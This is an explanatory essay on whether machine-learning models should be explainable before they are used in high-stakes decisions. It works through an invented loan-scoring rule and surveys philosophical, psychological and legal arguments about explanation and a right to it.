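# Explainability as a Condition for Using Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decisions

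## What makes a machine learning decision high-stakes and hard to understand?

Machine learning is a way of making a program from examples rather than from rules a developer writes out. For instance, a developer gives a computer the records of many past loans, and the computer works out a rule for telling good loans from bad ones. The resulting procedure, called a model, takes in facts about a new case and returns a prediction. Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and welfare offices use such predictions when they make decisions about people. Many of the models are so large, or their owners guard them so closely, that the people concerned cannot tell how a prediction was made. Explainability is whatever allows a person to understand a model's output. Many people hold that a model should inform serious decisions only if those who receive its output can understand it.

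A decision is high-stakes when it can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. The stakes depend on the decision, since the same technique can be used for trivial and serious ones. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), the field developed through low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements. A developer can judge a model for those tasks by its average performance, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person does almost no harm. Where the stakes are high, a single error may be unacceptable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, lists cases in which parole boards wrongly kept people in prison, poor bail decisions freed dangerous people, and a pollution model rated badly polluted air as safe to breathe.

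High stakes alone do not create a demand for explanation. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where algorithms have run for years without anyone expecting them to give reasons. Lives depend on these algorithms, but engineers can state the task completely and test whether the system performs it. People start asking for explanations when the designers cannot write everything that matters into the model. The survey's example is a criminal risk score, which ought to be fair as well as accurate. Similarly, a lender can count how many borrowers default but cannot tell from that count whether it treated an applicant fairly. Burkart and Huber also note that someone who gets a loan will probably never ask why, while someone who is refused would find the reasons interesting and useful.

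### From past cases to a decision

The standard method is supervised learning, so called because the developer supplies the right answers for the past cases. In Burkart and Huber's notation, each past case is a pair (x, y). The x is a list of numbers, the features: for a loan, perhaps the borrower's income, debts and missed payments. The y is the target, the outcome that the developer wants to predict, say 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A model is a function h that turns any x into an output h(x). To train it, the developer picks a family of functions and an error measure S, and an algorithm searches the family for the function with the smallest total error over the n past cases:

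S(h(x₁), y₁) + S(h(x₂), y₂) + … + S(h(xₙ), yₙ)

A common choice of S is the squared difference. If a borrower repaid (y = 1), an output of 0.8 gives an error of 0.04, and an output of 0.3 gives an error of 0.49. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside h until it can't reduce the total error any further, or can't reduce it enough to justify continuing. Developers then test the model on cases they held back from training, because a model can fit old records very well and still do badly on new ones.

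A feature gains weight only because it correlated with repayment in the records, whether or not it caused repayment.

Lenders usually want the model to output a score that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender then sets a cut-off, approving applicants who score at or above it and refusing the rest. Training does not determine the cut-off, which depends on what a default costs the lender, what a good loan earns, and how much risk its managers will accept that year. A lender that has become more cautious may therefore refuse an applicant it would previously have approved with the same score, and an explanation of the score alone would leave out the reason.

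Take an invented lender with an invented rule, much simpler than most real ones. It looks at income, at the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debts) and at missed payments:

score = 650 + 2 × (income in thousands − 40) − 2 × (debt ratio in per cent − 30) − 20 × missed payments

It takes off a further 30 points if the debt ratio is above 40 and the applicant has missed at least one payment. It approves applicants who score 620 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments scores 650 and gets the loan. Ana has an income of 35, a debt ratio of 45 and one missed payment.

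| | Ana's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 650 |
| Income in thousands | 35 | 2 × (35 − 40) = −10 |
| Debt ratio in per cent | 45 | −2 × (45 − 30) = −30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −20 × 1 = −20 |
| Debt ratio above 40 with a missed payment | yes | −30 |
| Score | | 560 |

Ana is 60 points short, so the lender refuses her. The last deduction, of 30 points, applies only when the debt ratio and the missed payment occur together, and nothing in the rule divides it between them. Statisticians call this an interaction. The lender's rule has only one, which is easy to follow, but a real model may combine hundreds of inputs, with interactions among many of them.

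The European Banking Authority (EBA), in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), put the share of EU banks deploying AI at 92 per cent, but that counts every use, including summarising documents. Credit scoring is one of the growing uses in the EBA's *Special topic* on AI, behind customer profiling and customer support. Supervisors at the European Central Bank looked more closely at the models in workshops with 13 banks. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, report that these banks mainly scored credit with models based on decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, such as whether the debt ratio is above 40, and a model may add up the answers of several hundred trees. None of the banks let a model keep learning once it was in use. Even so, a few banks seemed not to fully understand how some of their models arrived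 at results. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

### Secrecy, complexity and lack of expertise

A model is opaque, or a "black box", when the person affected cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of those affected, and the nature of machine learning algorithms themselves. The distinction is useful because fixing one source may not fix the others.

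Ana's lender has a rule that fits in two sentences, but the rule is opaque to Ana if the lender keeps it secret. Publishing it would immediately make it clear to her. The best-known case of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and many may not know they need to. Anyone who could read the formula would see the omission.

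Publishing a model helps much less when the problem is complexity. Suppose the lender replaced its rule with a model of 500 trees and put them all on its website. Neither Ana nor the staff who trained the model could keep it all in mind. Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Deep neural networks are even harder to follow, because they pass the input through many layers of arithmetic, each using the results of the last, and the numbers inside correspond to nothing a loan officer would recognise. Complicated models also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if typing errors occur at a rate of 1 per cent, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one (about 73 per cent for 130 independent entries). A defendant who cannot follow the calculation would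 struggle to notice such an error.

A decision can also be hard to understand because the reader lacks expertise. An analyst can understand the lender's published rule at a glance, while someone who doesn't know the term "debt ratio" may get nothing from it. Putting the rule in familiar terms helps, as does some teaching. Rudin defines a black box only by secrecy and complexity, and treats a complex model as one that no human can comprehend. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, object that this is too binary. They place models on a continuous spectrum of understanding, where a model's position depends partly on the reader's background knowledge. Size matters too, since most people can follow a decision tree with five questions but hardly anyone can follow one with five hundred. The spectrum view seems right, and it means that calling a model a black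 box is incomplete without saying for whom.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One of two broad ways to deal with complexity is to avoid it by building an interpretable model, which a person can follow from input to output. Examples include the lender's rule and a decision tree that reaches its answer after at most three questions. Rudin doubts that a single definition of interpretability can apply to all fields. In practice, the designer restricts the model's form to suit the subject, for instance by allowing only a handful of features or requiring that a higher income never lowers the score.

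The other way keeps the opaque model and adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces after training. Often the method fits a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If a model with 500 trees had refused Ana, such a method might produce the explanation that her debt ratio counted most against her. Ana might receive the same explanation with the interpretable rule, but then she or an adviser could check it against the calculation in the table above. The post-hoc explanation describes a calculation that she cannot follow, and it may be wrong. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did.

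Burkart and Huber observe that writers often use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, though many reserve "interpretability" for understanding how the whole model works and "explainability" for explanations of models that cannot be understood on their own. The banks in the European Central Bank's workshops also disagreed on what explainability means.

### How the demand arose

People wanted computers to explain their advice long before machine learning became common. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists, and could list the rules they had used. One rule in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, was that a patient with an infection who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal one. A doctor who asked why was shown the rule, but not how living there leads to the infection. *Explanation in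 Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) recounts that physicians ignored advice that came without a rationale, and that listing the program's steps turned out to be a poor rationale. Research declined along with expert systems in the early 1990s, and Mueller and colleagues call the next two decades the "Explainability Winter". It ended when deep learning spread and developers often could not tell how their own systems worked. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes its aim as models that end users can understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage. Its examples of users are an intelligence analyst and the operator of an autonomous vehicle, who work with a system's output, unlike Ana, who is affected by it. Since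 then language models, which learn from text to produce text, have brought AI into the writing of documents for such decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score business borrowers and draft the loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules to match. At First Internet Bank of Indiana, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026), AI agents have cut the compliance review of a small-business loan application from eight to ten hours to under one. That review is a step towards the lending decision, and a person still has to be able to rely on it.

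### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance is whether people go along with a decision, while acceptability is whether they have good reason to. The physicians who ignored expert systems withheld acceptance. Writers on explainability confuse the two because the words are so similar, but evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. Burkart and Huber are mostly concerned with acceptance. They write that people do not trust blindly, so a model needs trust and acceptance before anyone can deploy it. Sokol and Flach make the bolder claim that a system's explainability determines its acceptability, though they assume this more than they argue for it.

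Researchers can measure acceptance by watching what people do, but people may accept or reject a system for reasons that have little to do with explanation. MYCIN failed to catch on partly because the wards had no computer terminals and a consultation took twenty minutes. People can also accept a system too easily. Mueller and colleagues give the example of doctors who are told that a system draws on the best physicians in the country. They may well be persuaded to adopt it without learning where it is weak.

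Suppose a clerk typed 45 for Ana's debt ratio when the true figure was 25. Her correct score would have been 650 − 10 + 10 − 20 = 630, enough for the loan. If she receives a polite refusal letter and does not contest it, she will have accepted a decision that she had good reason to reject.

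## Who explains what to whom?

If the lender had printed the debt ratio on file, 45 per cent, in its refusal letter, Ana would have spotted the clerk's mistake because she knows her true ratio is 25 per cent. A loan officer who had never seen her accounts would have missed it.

The psychologist Denis Hilton pointed out that the verb "explain" involves a provider, some content and a recipient, since someone explains something to someone. He therefore separated finding a cause, which a person can do alone, from conveying it to someone else to close a gap in that person's knowledge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of philosophical and psychological research on everyday explanation, builds on Hilton's remark about the verb.

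Many philosophers have defined explanation without reference to the person who receives it. Robert Nozick treated it as a relation between truths that holds whether or not anyone knows about it. On his account, nothing explains itself, no two things explain each other, and if A explains B and B explains C, then A explains C. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) objects that Nozick gives no argument for any of this. Mathematicians can derive the axiom of choice from Zorn's lemma and vice versa, and which one seems to explain the other depends partly on which a student met first. In a long chain, each link may explain the next without the first explaining the last. A more practical objection is that Nozick's account does not distinguish explanations from other reasons. "The algorithm's output was no" is a reason why a bank refused a loan, but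 it gives the applicant little insight, just as "because I said so" gives little to a child who wants another sweet.

Besold and Uckelman say that a practical explanation must relate to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. For example, if someone asks why a car is red, the useful answer in a physics lesson is about wavelengths, but in a police search for a blue car it is that somebody repainted it. They require only approximate truth because scientists learned a great deal from models of the atom that later turned out to be wrong. But they don't say how much truth is enough, which is a serious gap for decisions about individuals. Unlike physicists, who can replace a poor model with a better one, Ana gets one letter, and an explanation that is roughly right for most applicants may be wrong for her.

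### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, made the listener's knowledge part of a mathematical definition. They describe the world with a set of equations, which determine some facts from others, and a context, which settles whatever the equations take as given. The lender's rule can serve as the equations and an applicant's file as the context. Let K be the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. A fact X = x explains an outcome relative to K if it meets four conditions:

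1. The outcome occurs in every context in K, since the listener already knows that it happened.
2. In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a cause of the outcome.
3. No part of X = x would do the same job alone.
4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so it is possible but would be news.

Roughly, a fact is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The full test also covers cases such as two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest, when either match alone would have burned it down. Each match counts as a cause because it would have made the difference if the other arsonist had not dropped one.

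Take a loan officer who knows the lender's rule but has not opened Ana's file. The officer knows that her income is 35, that the lender refused her, and that her file must be one of these three:

| Possible file | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score | Score with a ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 600 | 600 |
| B | 45 | 0 | 610 | 640 |
| C (Ana's) | 45 | 1 | 560 | 620 |

The sentence "her debt ratio was 45" passes every test. All three files lead to refusal. In files B and C, a ratio of 30 would have raised the score to at least 620, so the ratio caused the refusal in both. The sentence gives a single fact, and that fact is new to the officer, who could not previously rule out file A.

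If 45 really is Ana's ratio, the same sentence explains nothing to her, because she already knows it. She lacks a part of the rule that the officer already knows, the joint penalty of 30 points for a high debt ratio with a missed payment.

Halpern and Pearl describe this reversal with an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos needs to hear about his job. To cover both, they extend the definition to listeners who are unsure of the equations, so that an explanation consists of a statement about how causes work and a fact. But the formal version still requires that the listener not already know the fact. Read strictly, it gives Ana no explanation, because she knows every fact about herself that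 the rule uses.

People adjust their explanations to their listeners without formal training. Miller reports an experiment in which Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to mention whatever they thought the partner did not know.

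### A speaker who chooses the message

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adds a speaker to Halpern and Pearl's definition, which has only a listener. The listener has a choice to make and is unsure how the world works. On hearing "this happened because of X", the listener discards every possibility in which X was not a cause. The speaker foresees this and picks a message by weighing how good the resulting choice will be against how long or obscure the message is. A listener who understands how the speaker chooses messages can also learn from what the speaker leaves out. An explanation is good to the extent that the listener acts better after hearing it than they would have otherwise.

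In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but doesn't know whether either can cause a fire, and his own roof is thatched. In fact, the fire needed both. Blaming the thatch and blaming the drought would each rule out one of four equally likely possibilities, so the two answers are equally informative, but only blaming the thatch helps Bob decide whether to replace his roof. Halpern and Pearl's definition rejects that explanation because Bob considers it possible that the drought alone caused the fire. Harding and colleagues keep the definition's requirement that the listener knows the outcome and drop its other three requirements.

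Their method works for Ana too. She knows her data and her score of 560, and she knows that each point on the debt ratio lowers her score by 2. Suppose she thinks two rules are equally likely: the real one, which has a joint penalty, and one that simply takes off 50 points for a missed payment. Both give her 560. She wants to pay down her debts and reapply.

| Ana's plan | Score under the real rule | Score under the other rule |
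|---|---|---|
| Cut the ratio to 30 | 620, approved | 590, refused |
| Cut the ratio to 15 | 650, approved | 620, approved |

Suppose the loan has a value of 10 to her, the smaller cut −2 and the larger cut −6. Without an explanation, she makes the larger cut, because it has a certain value of 4, while the smaller has an expected value of 3 (the average of 8 if she gets the loan and −2 if she doesn't). If the lender tells her about the joint penalty, she makes the smaller cut and ends up with 8 instead of 4, so that explanation has a goodness of 4. "Because your debt ratio was 45" has a goodness of zero because it is true under both rules and so doesn't change her choice.

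It may also mislead her. If Ana believes the lender is trying to help, she will reason that it would have mentioned any joint penalty, and conclude that the other rule applies. Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows all the relevant facts and wants only to be useful, though they note that later work could relax both assumptions.

### Who gives the explanation

Real providers may lack the evidence. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, work through a loan application and find several parties on the lender's side. The developer may be the lender or an outside company. The employee who talks to the applicant enters the details and passes on the result, while senior staff set the policy that turns a score into a decision. A lender may buy its scores from a supplier. The supplier would know about the joint penalty but not the lender's cut-off, and the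 lender might not know about the penalty. Without the other's help, neither could tell Ana that a ratio of 30 would be just enough to get her the loan.

Zhong (2026) proposes a framework in *GFGE* for describing how explanations are produced, which would expose such gaps by recording the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim. An analyst reads evidence from the data, the model and its output, then gives the recipient an account, which the recipient may understand differently. If the evidence for a necessary claim is missing, the analyst marks the claim as unresolved. For example, a search may show that a lower debt ratio would change the decision without showing that the applicant could achieve one. Zhong presents the framework as a way to describe methods and has not tested whether it leaves recipients better informed.

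Providers can also have reasons to withhold information from recipients. According to Tomsett and colleagues, a lender may fear that applicants who understand its system will game it, and a system's owner may want to protect its intellectual property. The owner ultimately decides how much to show to whom. Ana's lender might tell her only that her debt ratio was too high. That is true and keeps the joint penalty secret, but the omission may lead Ana to pay off far more debt than she needs to.

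Listeners are less likely to be misled if they know that a speaker is biased. Miller describes a study in which Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident, attributed either to the driver or to a neutral bystander. People trusted the bystander more, and they later recalled false assumptions in the account as facts only when it came from the bystander. An applicant who regards a computer-generated letter as neutral could be misled in the same way, although the study did not test that.

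### Why this rather than that?

Miller finds that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes, and that they choose those causes by comparison. A complete account of why the lender refused Ana would include the records of every past borrower who shaped the rule, which is more than anyone wants. A "why" question usually means "why this rather than that?", even if the speaker doesn't say the second half. Miller calls the alternative the foil. His example is a program that classifies pictures of small animals. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the program should answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It can leave out the number of eyes, which also differs, unless someone asks about it.

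The same refusal raises different questions depending on the foil. Perhaps Ana's brother also earns 35 and missed a payment, but the lender approved him with a debt ratio of 30. If she asks why the lender refused her and not him, the answer is the debt ratio. If she has added up the separate deductions and asks why she scored 560 rather than 590, the answer is the joint penalty. But the joint penalty does not explain why the lender refused her rather than approving her, since 590 would also have been too low.

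A provider who does not know the recipient's foil has to guess. Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal one, which for a lender might be a typical approved applicant. He also warns against relying on statistics alone. Telling Ana that people with her score often default is unsatisfying unless she also hears what causes the pattern.

Adding content can make an explanation worse. Miller recounts an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When the researchers added irrelevant details, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. People evidently assumed that the details mattered, because the effect disappeared in a later study when participants learned that they had been picked at random. Similarly, a lender that lists twelve factors, most of them trivial, may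 make the factor that decided the case seem less important.

### Who receives it

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles that a person can have in relation to a machine learning system. One person may have several roles, and people have different questions in each.

| Role | In the loan example | What the person wants to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Developers at the lender or an outside company | How to improve the system |
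| Operator | Staff who deal with applicants | What to enter and what to pass on |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending policy | Whether the decisions are good |
| Decision-subject | Ana | Why the lender refused, and how to challenge or change that |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers | How their records affect decisions about others |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | How the system reached past decisions |

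It is not always clear who holds which role. In a medical example, Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision, since the doctor weighs the system's advice but the patient ultimately chooses the treatment. They call their model of the roles a first draft, but it still shows why one explanation will rarely serve everyone. An examiner may need to rerun an old version of the machine learning model on new inputs, which would be of little use to Ana.

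Explanations have not always gone to the people affected by a decision. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about thirty people at roughly twenty organisations on their use of explanation methods. Most of the explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to find faults in models. Of the eight uses the study details, five served engineers and three served other staff, including loan officers. In one of the five, engineers received statements of what would have changed the output of a model dealing with access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

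The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. The explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others risked revealing private data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for. Most of the people interviewed about actual use came from members of one industry and research partnership, so the study documents early practice in a small group and cannot show what lenders do today.

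### Does it all depend on the listener?

Even if an explanation depends on its recipient, satisfying the recipient isn't enough to make it a good one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that context determines which facts are relevant to a "why" question. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if nothing limits the choice of context, anything can explain anything. Besold and Uckelman answer that even then some explanations would be better than others. Stories about Zeus and his thunderbolts may have satisfied people and told them what to do (make a sacrifice), but they are bad explanations because they are so far from the truth.

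Harding and colleagues give a stronger answer, that "because X" is true only if X was a cause, whoever is listening. The listener's needs only determine which of the true answers is best. Van Fraassen used the example of a fatal road accident, which a doctor might put down to haemorrhage, a lawyer to a negligent driver and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. Harding and colleagues point out that all three can be right, since they describe different parts of one chain of causes to people with different jobs. By contrast, a man's birth control pills don't explain why he hasn't become pregnant, even if hearing about them may make someone less surprised that he hasn't.

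For a machine learning decision, the relevant causes are those in the model and in the policy that acts on its output. Ana's lender cannot explain its refusal by citing her postcode, even if she would find that convincing, because its rule ignores postcodes. Heavy debts may well lead people to default, but that explains the refusal only if the rule penalises debt. Halpern and Pearl's basic definition does not require the cited fact to be true, but they note that this requirement is easy to add, and it should be added for high-stakes decisions. Every recipient's explanation must then be true to the model, though what is relevant and intelligible varies between recipients.

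Two attempts at a common terminology in 2026 differ on whether an explanation must be true by definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and first defines an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group to understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. The researchers then tightened this to "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to understanding. The representative member is a practical choice, because a lender that sends thousands of letters cannot find out what each applicant knows. Requiring proof is less practical, because, as Leue and colleagues admit, complete correctness is a problem for models of a system's surroundings. They tested their requirements only on two invented traffic scenarios.

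Zhong instead defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make something understandable, and treats faithfulness as a separate question. This definition is more useful for judging existing methods. If only correct accounts counted as explanations, "an unfaithful explanation" would be a contradiction, and it would be harder to describe an applicant who understood a letter perfectly but formed a false belief about the model from it.

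### Explanation as conversation

The provider rarely knows what the recipient knows, so it helps to let the recipient ask questions. Hilton held that explanations follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which hold that speakers should say what they have evidence for, say as much as the other person needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear. Miller stresses that such an exchange does not require speech. Clicking on part of a picture can serve as a question, and highlighting the legs that the program counted can serve as an answer.

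The philosopher Douglas Walton set out rules for such exchanges, which have an opening, an exploration and a closing stage. The closing stage is the hardest to get right, because a recipient may wrongly claim to understand, and repeating the explanation back proves little. Walton therefore lets the explainer test the recipient with new questions. For example, the lender could ask Ana what her score would be with a debt ratio of 38. If she answers 604, she has understood that the joint penalty would no longer apply. Walton also lets the parties stop for practical reasons, since a recipient could otherwise ask "why?" for ever.

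Programmers tried to build systems of this kind long before the current wave of research. Miller describes EDGE, a program by Alison Cawsey that explained complex subjects step by step. It kept a record of what the user seemed to know, revised that record when the user asked for clarification, and adapted the rest of the explanation. Cawsey tried it on only a few people and made no formal comparison, so the trial shows that such a dialogue is feasible but not that it works better than a good letter.

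An explanation can also turn into an argument. Antaki and Leudar, whose research Miller summarises, found that most statements in everyday explanations support a claim that the listener might doubt. Later researchers wrote rules for moving between explanation and argument, with a record of what each side has accepted. If the lender tells Ana that her debt ratio was 45 and she replies that it is 25, she is disputing the figure rather than asking why the lender refused her. The lender must then produce its evidence or correct the file.

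## Why should the recipient of a model's output be able to understand it?

Ana can dispute the 45 per cent figure only if the lender tells her it used that figure, so the lender has a reason to explain its refusal. The requirement at issue is stronger, because it would bar the lender from using a model on her application unless the people who receive the output can understand it. Sokol and Flach seem to support this requirement with their claim that explainability determines acceptability.

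Explaining a decision is not enough to make it acceptable, so the claim is false if that is what "determines" means. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines an algorithm whose explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. Everyone can understand that explanation, and it shows that the refusal was unacceptable. The claim could instead mean that no unexplained decision is acceptable. But Sokol and Flach call for balancing predictive power and explainability according to the stakes, so that a car's autopilot and a food recommender are treated differently. Striking such a balance sometimes means giving up some explainability for enough accuracy, which a strict precondition would never allow.

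Four arguments try to show that understanding is necessary. They differ over who has to understand, and what.

### Knowing the rules and speaking up

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares such cases to that of Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever naming the charge. She calls what these people lack informed self-advocacy. It consists of having a say in what the rules are, being able to plan one's life so as to satisfy them, and being able to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

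1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution that they cannot avoid has power over them.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other measures would.
4. Institutions can give explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The argument takes its form from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject an arrangement that imposes it. Vredenburgh counts some private institutions as unavoidable because people can hardly do without what those institutions offer.

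The decision subject is the person who must understand, but she mostly needs general information. Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules and the main reasons for them, and to explain what usually leads to the results that the rules reward. Ana's lender would publish its scoring rule, justify the extra penalty for high debt combined with a missed payment, and tell applicants what generally helps borrowers repay. It would not have to trace the calculation for each applicant. Vredenburgh argues that tailoring explanations to everyone would cost institutions too much, and that most readers could not understand very detailed ones. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, along with free experts who help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

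An Australian case shows how a general description of an algorithm can help people challenge its decisions. The government looked for welfare fraud with an algorithm that estimated each claimant's fortnightly income by assuming that people earn evenly through the year. Many claimants with seasonal or irregular work therefore received debt notices for periods when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigns had publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without knowing the details of their own calculation.

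An applicant needs a much more precise description of the rule to find an error in her own file than to find a fault in the rule itself. If the lender published its exact rule, Ana could put in her true debt ratio, see that she qualified, and conclude that the lender had made a mistake. If it told applicants only that it considers income, debts and missed payments, she couldn't tell whether it had made one.

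In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right, because the popular versions of it are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at securing what matters. The typing error supports them, since Ana could find it by checking her data, without learning the rule. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Rarity alone does not settle the matter, however, because nobody can tell in advance which refusals are unjustified, so an institution would have to explain all of them to be sure of covering those few. The disagreement therefore depends on how much effort that would take, which is almost none for the lender's rule and may be a great deal for a model with 500 trees.

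Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar matters of science policy. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, because the right she defends also covers human bureaucracies.

Another objection is that people need evidence of wrongdoing more than they need explanations. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score as evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father and, without the employer's reasons for using the test, would probably not realise they had grounds for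 complaint. This is convincing, but it also suggests that a lawyer's understanding can substitute for the applicant's. If a free expert studies the rules and looks for patterns across many cases, as Vredenburgh proposes, the expert needs the detailed explanation and the applicant mainly needs to know that the expert exists.

Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that a moral requirement of explainability should call for explanations that guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support moral and legal judgements about it, and that current methods often cannot provide them. A lender may still owe Ana such an explanation even if no method can produce one for its current model, because the lender chose that model and can use another.

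For this reason, Vredenburgh's argument sometimes leads to a ban. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations, provided they leave everyone equally well placed to compete. She treats credit as an entitlement and a single job application as lower-stakes. The demands also depend on the rest of society. If the government made banks use several different scoring models, an applicant rejected under one could try another and would have less need of a personal explanation. Ana's argument for a strict precondition is therefore much stronger if she cannot borrow elsewhere.

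### Power that people can judge

Ana's interest in her own loan is not the only interest in how institutions decide. A person who never claims welfare may still object if the state settles claims on grounds that nobody can examine. Political philosophers base this objection on the idea of public reason:

1. An institution exercises power legitimately only if it can justify its rules and decisions by principles that the people under its power could share.
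2. People can judge such a justification only if they know the grounds for the rules and decisions.
3. An opaque model hides those grounds.
4. Therefore, an institution that uses an opaque model must explain it or lose its legitimacy.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's worry that opaque models in public institutions may conflict with democratic values. They adopt Reuben Binns's standard of justification, that rules should not depend on controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. In their view, a public institution should set out the rules under which it uses a model.

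The recipient here is the public, and the explanation concerns the model as a whole. Huang and Grote contrast this with contestation, which concerns a decision about one person. They point out that an applicant who contests a refusal bears the burden of proof and has to find the error herself, whereas here the developer and the institution have to show that the model is reliable.

Developers also have to show that a model predicts the right thing, but they often cannot measure what they care about and use something else in its place. Huang and Grote give the example of health costs, which may not adequately reflect health needs. A hospital could correctly explain each patient's score by pointing to low past bills, and the patients might never learn that the model predicts costs rather than health needs.

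Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives the example of Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm recommends rejecting. Knowing which features of her CV counted against her does not explain why anyone should trust the prediction. For that, people need to know how the developer chose the training data, the features that represent Nora and the learning method, since other choices might have led to another result. Kasirzadeh argues that ethicists, policymakers and social scientists also need such explanations.

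But the argument from public reason has a gap, because citizens could judge a model's purpose, data and test results without being able to follow how it reached any particular output. Huang and Grote compare this to public trust in science, where experts check the results and everyone else is entitled to an assurance that they have done so properly. They note that Dishaw (2025) argues instead that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. That view is most plausible when the state does something grave to one person. A prisoner denied parole can fairly reply that a model's success with other prisoners does not show that it is right about him.

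The legal principle of due process is a narrower version of this argument. It requires the state to give people notice and a hearing before it infringes their core rights. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four legal purposes of giving reasons for a decision. Giving reasons is meant to make decisions better and more just, help people challenge them, respect the people on both sides as autonomous agents, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

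Having to give reasons improves decisions mainly by affecting the person who makes them. An official who has to justify a decision in writing takes more care over it and avoids conclusions that would be embarrassing to defend. An explanation that software adds to a model's output has no such effect on the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations for end users are good only at strengthening authority, which makes them dangerous because people can use them to manipulate others. Such explanations may lead people to accept decisions they should reject.

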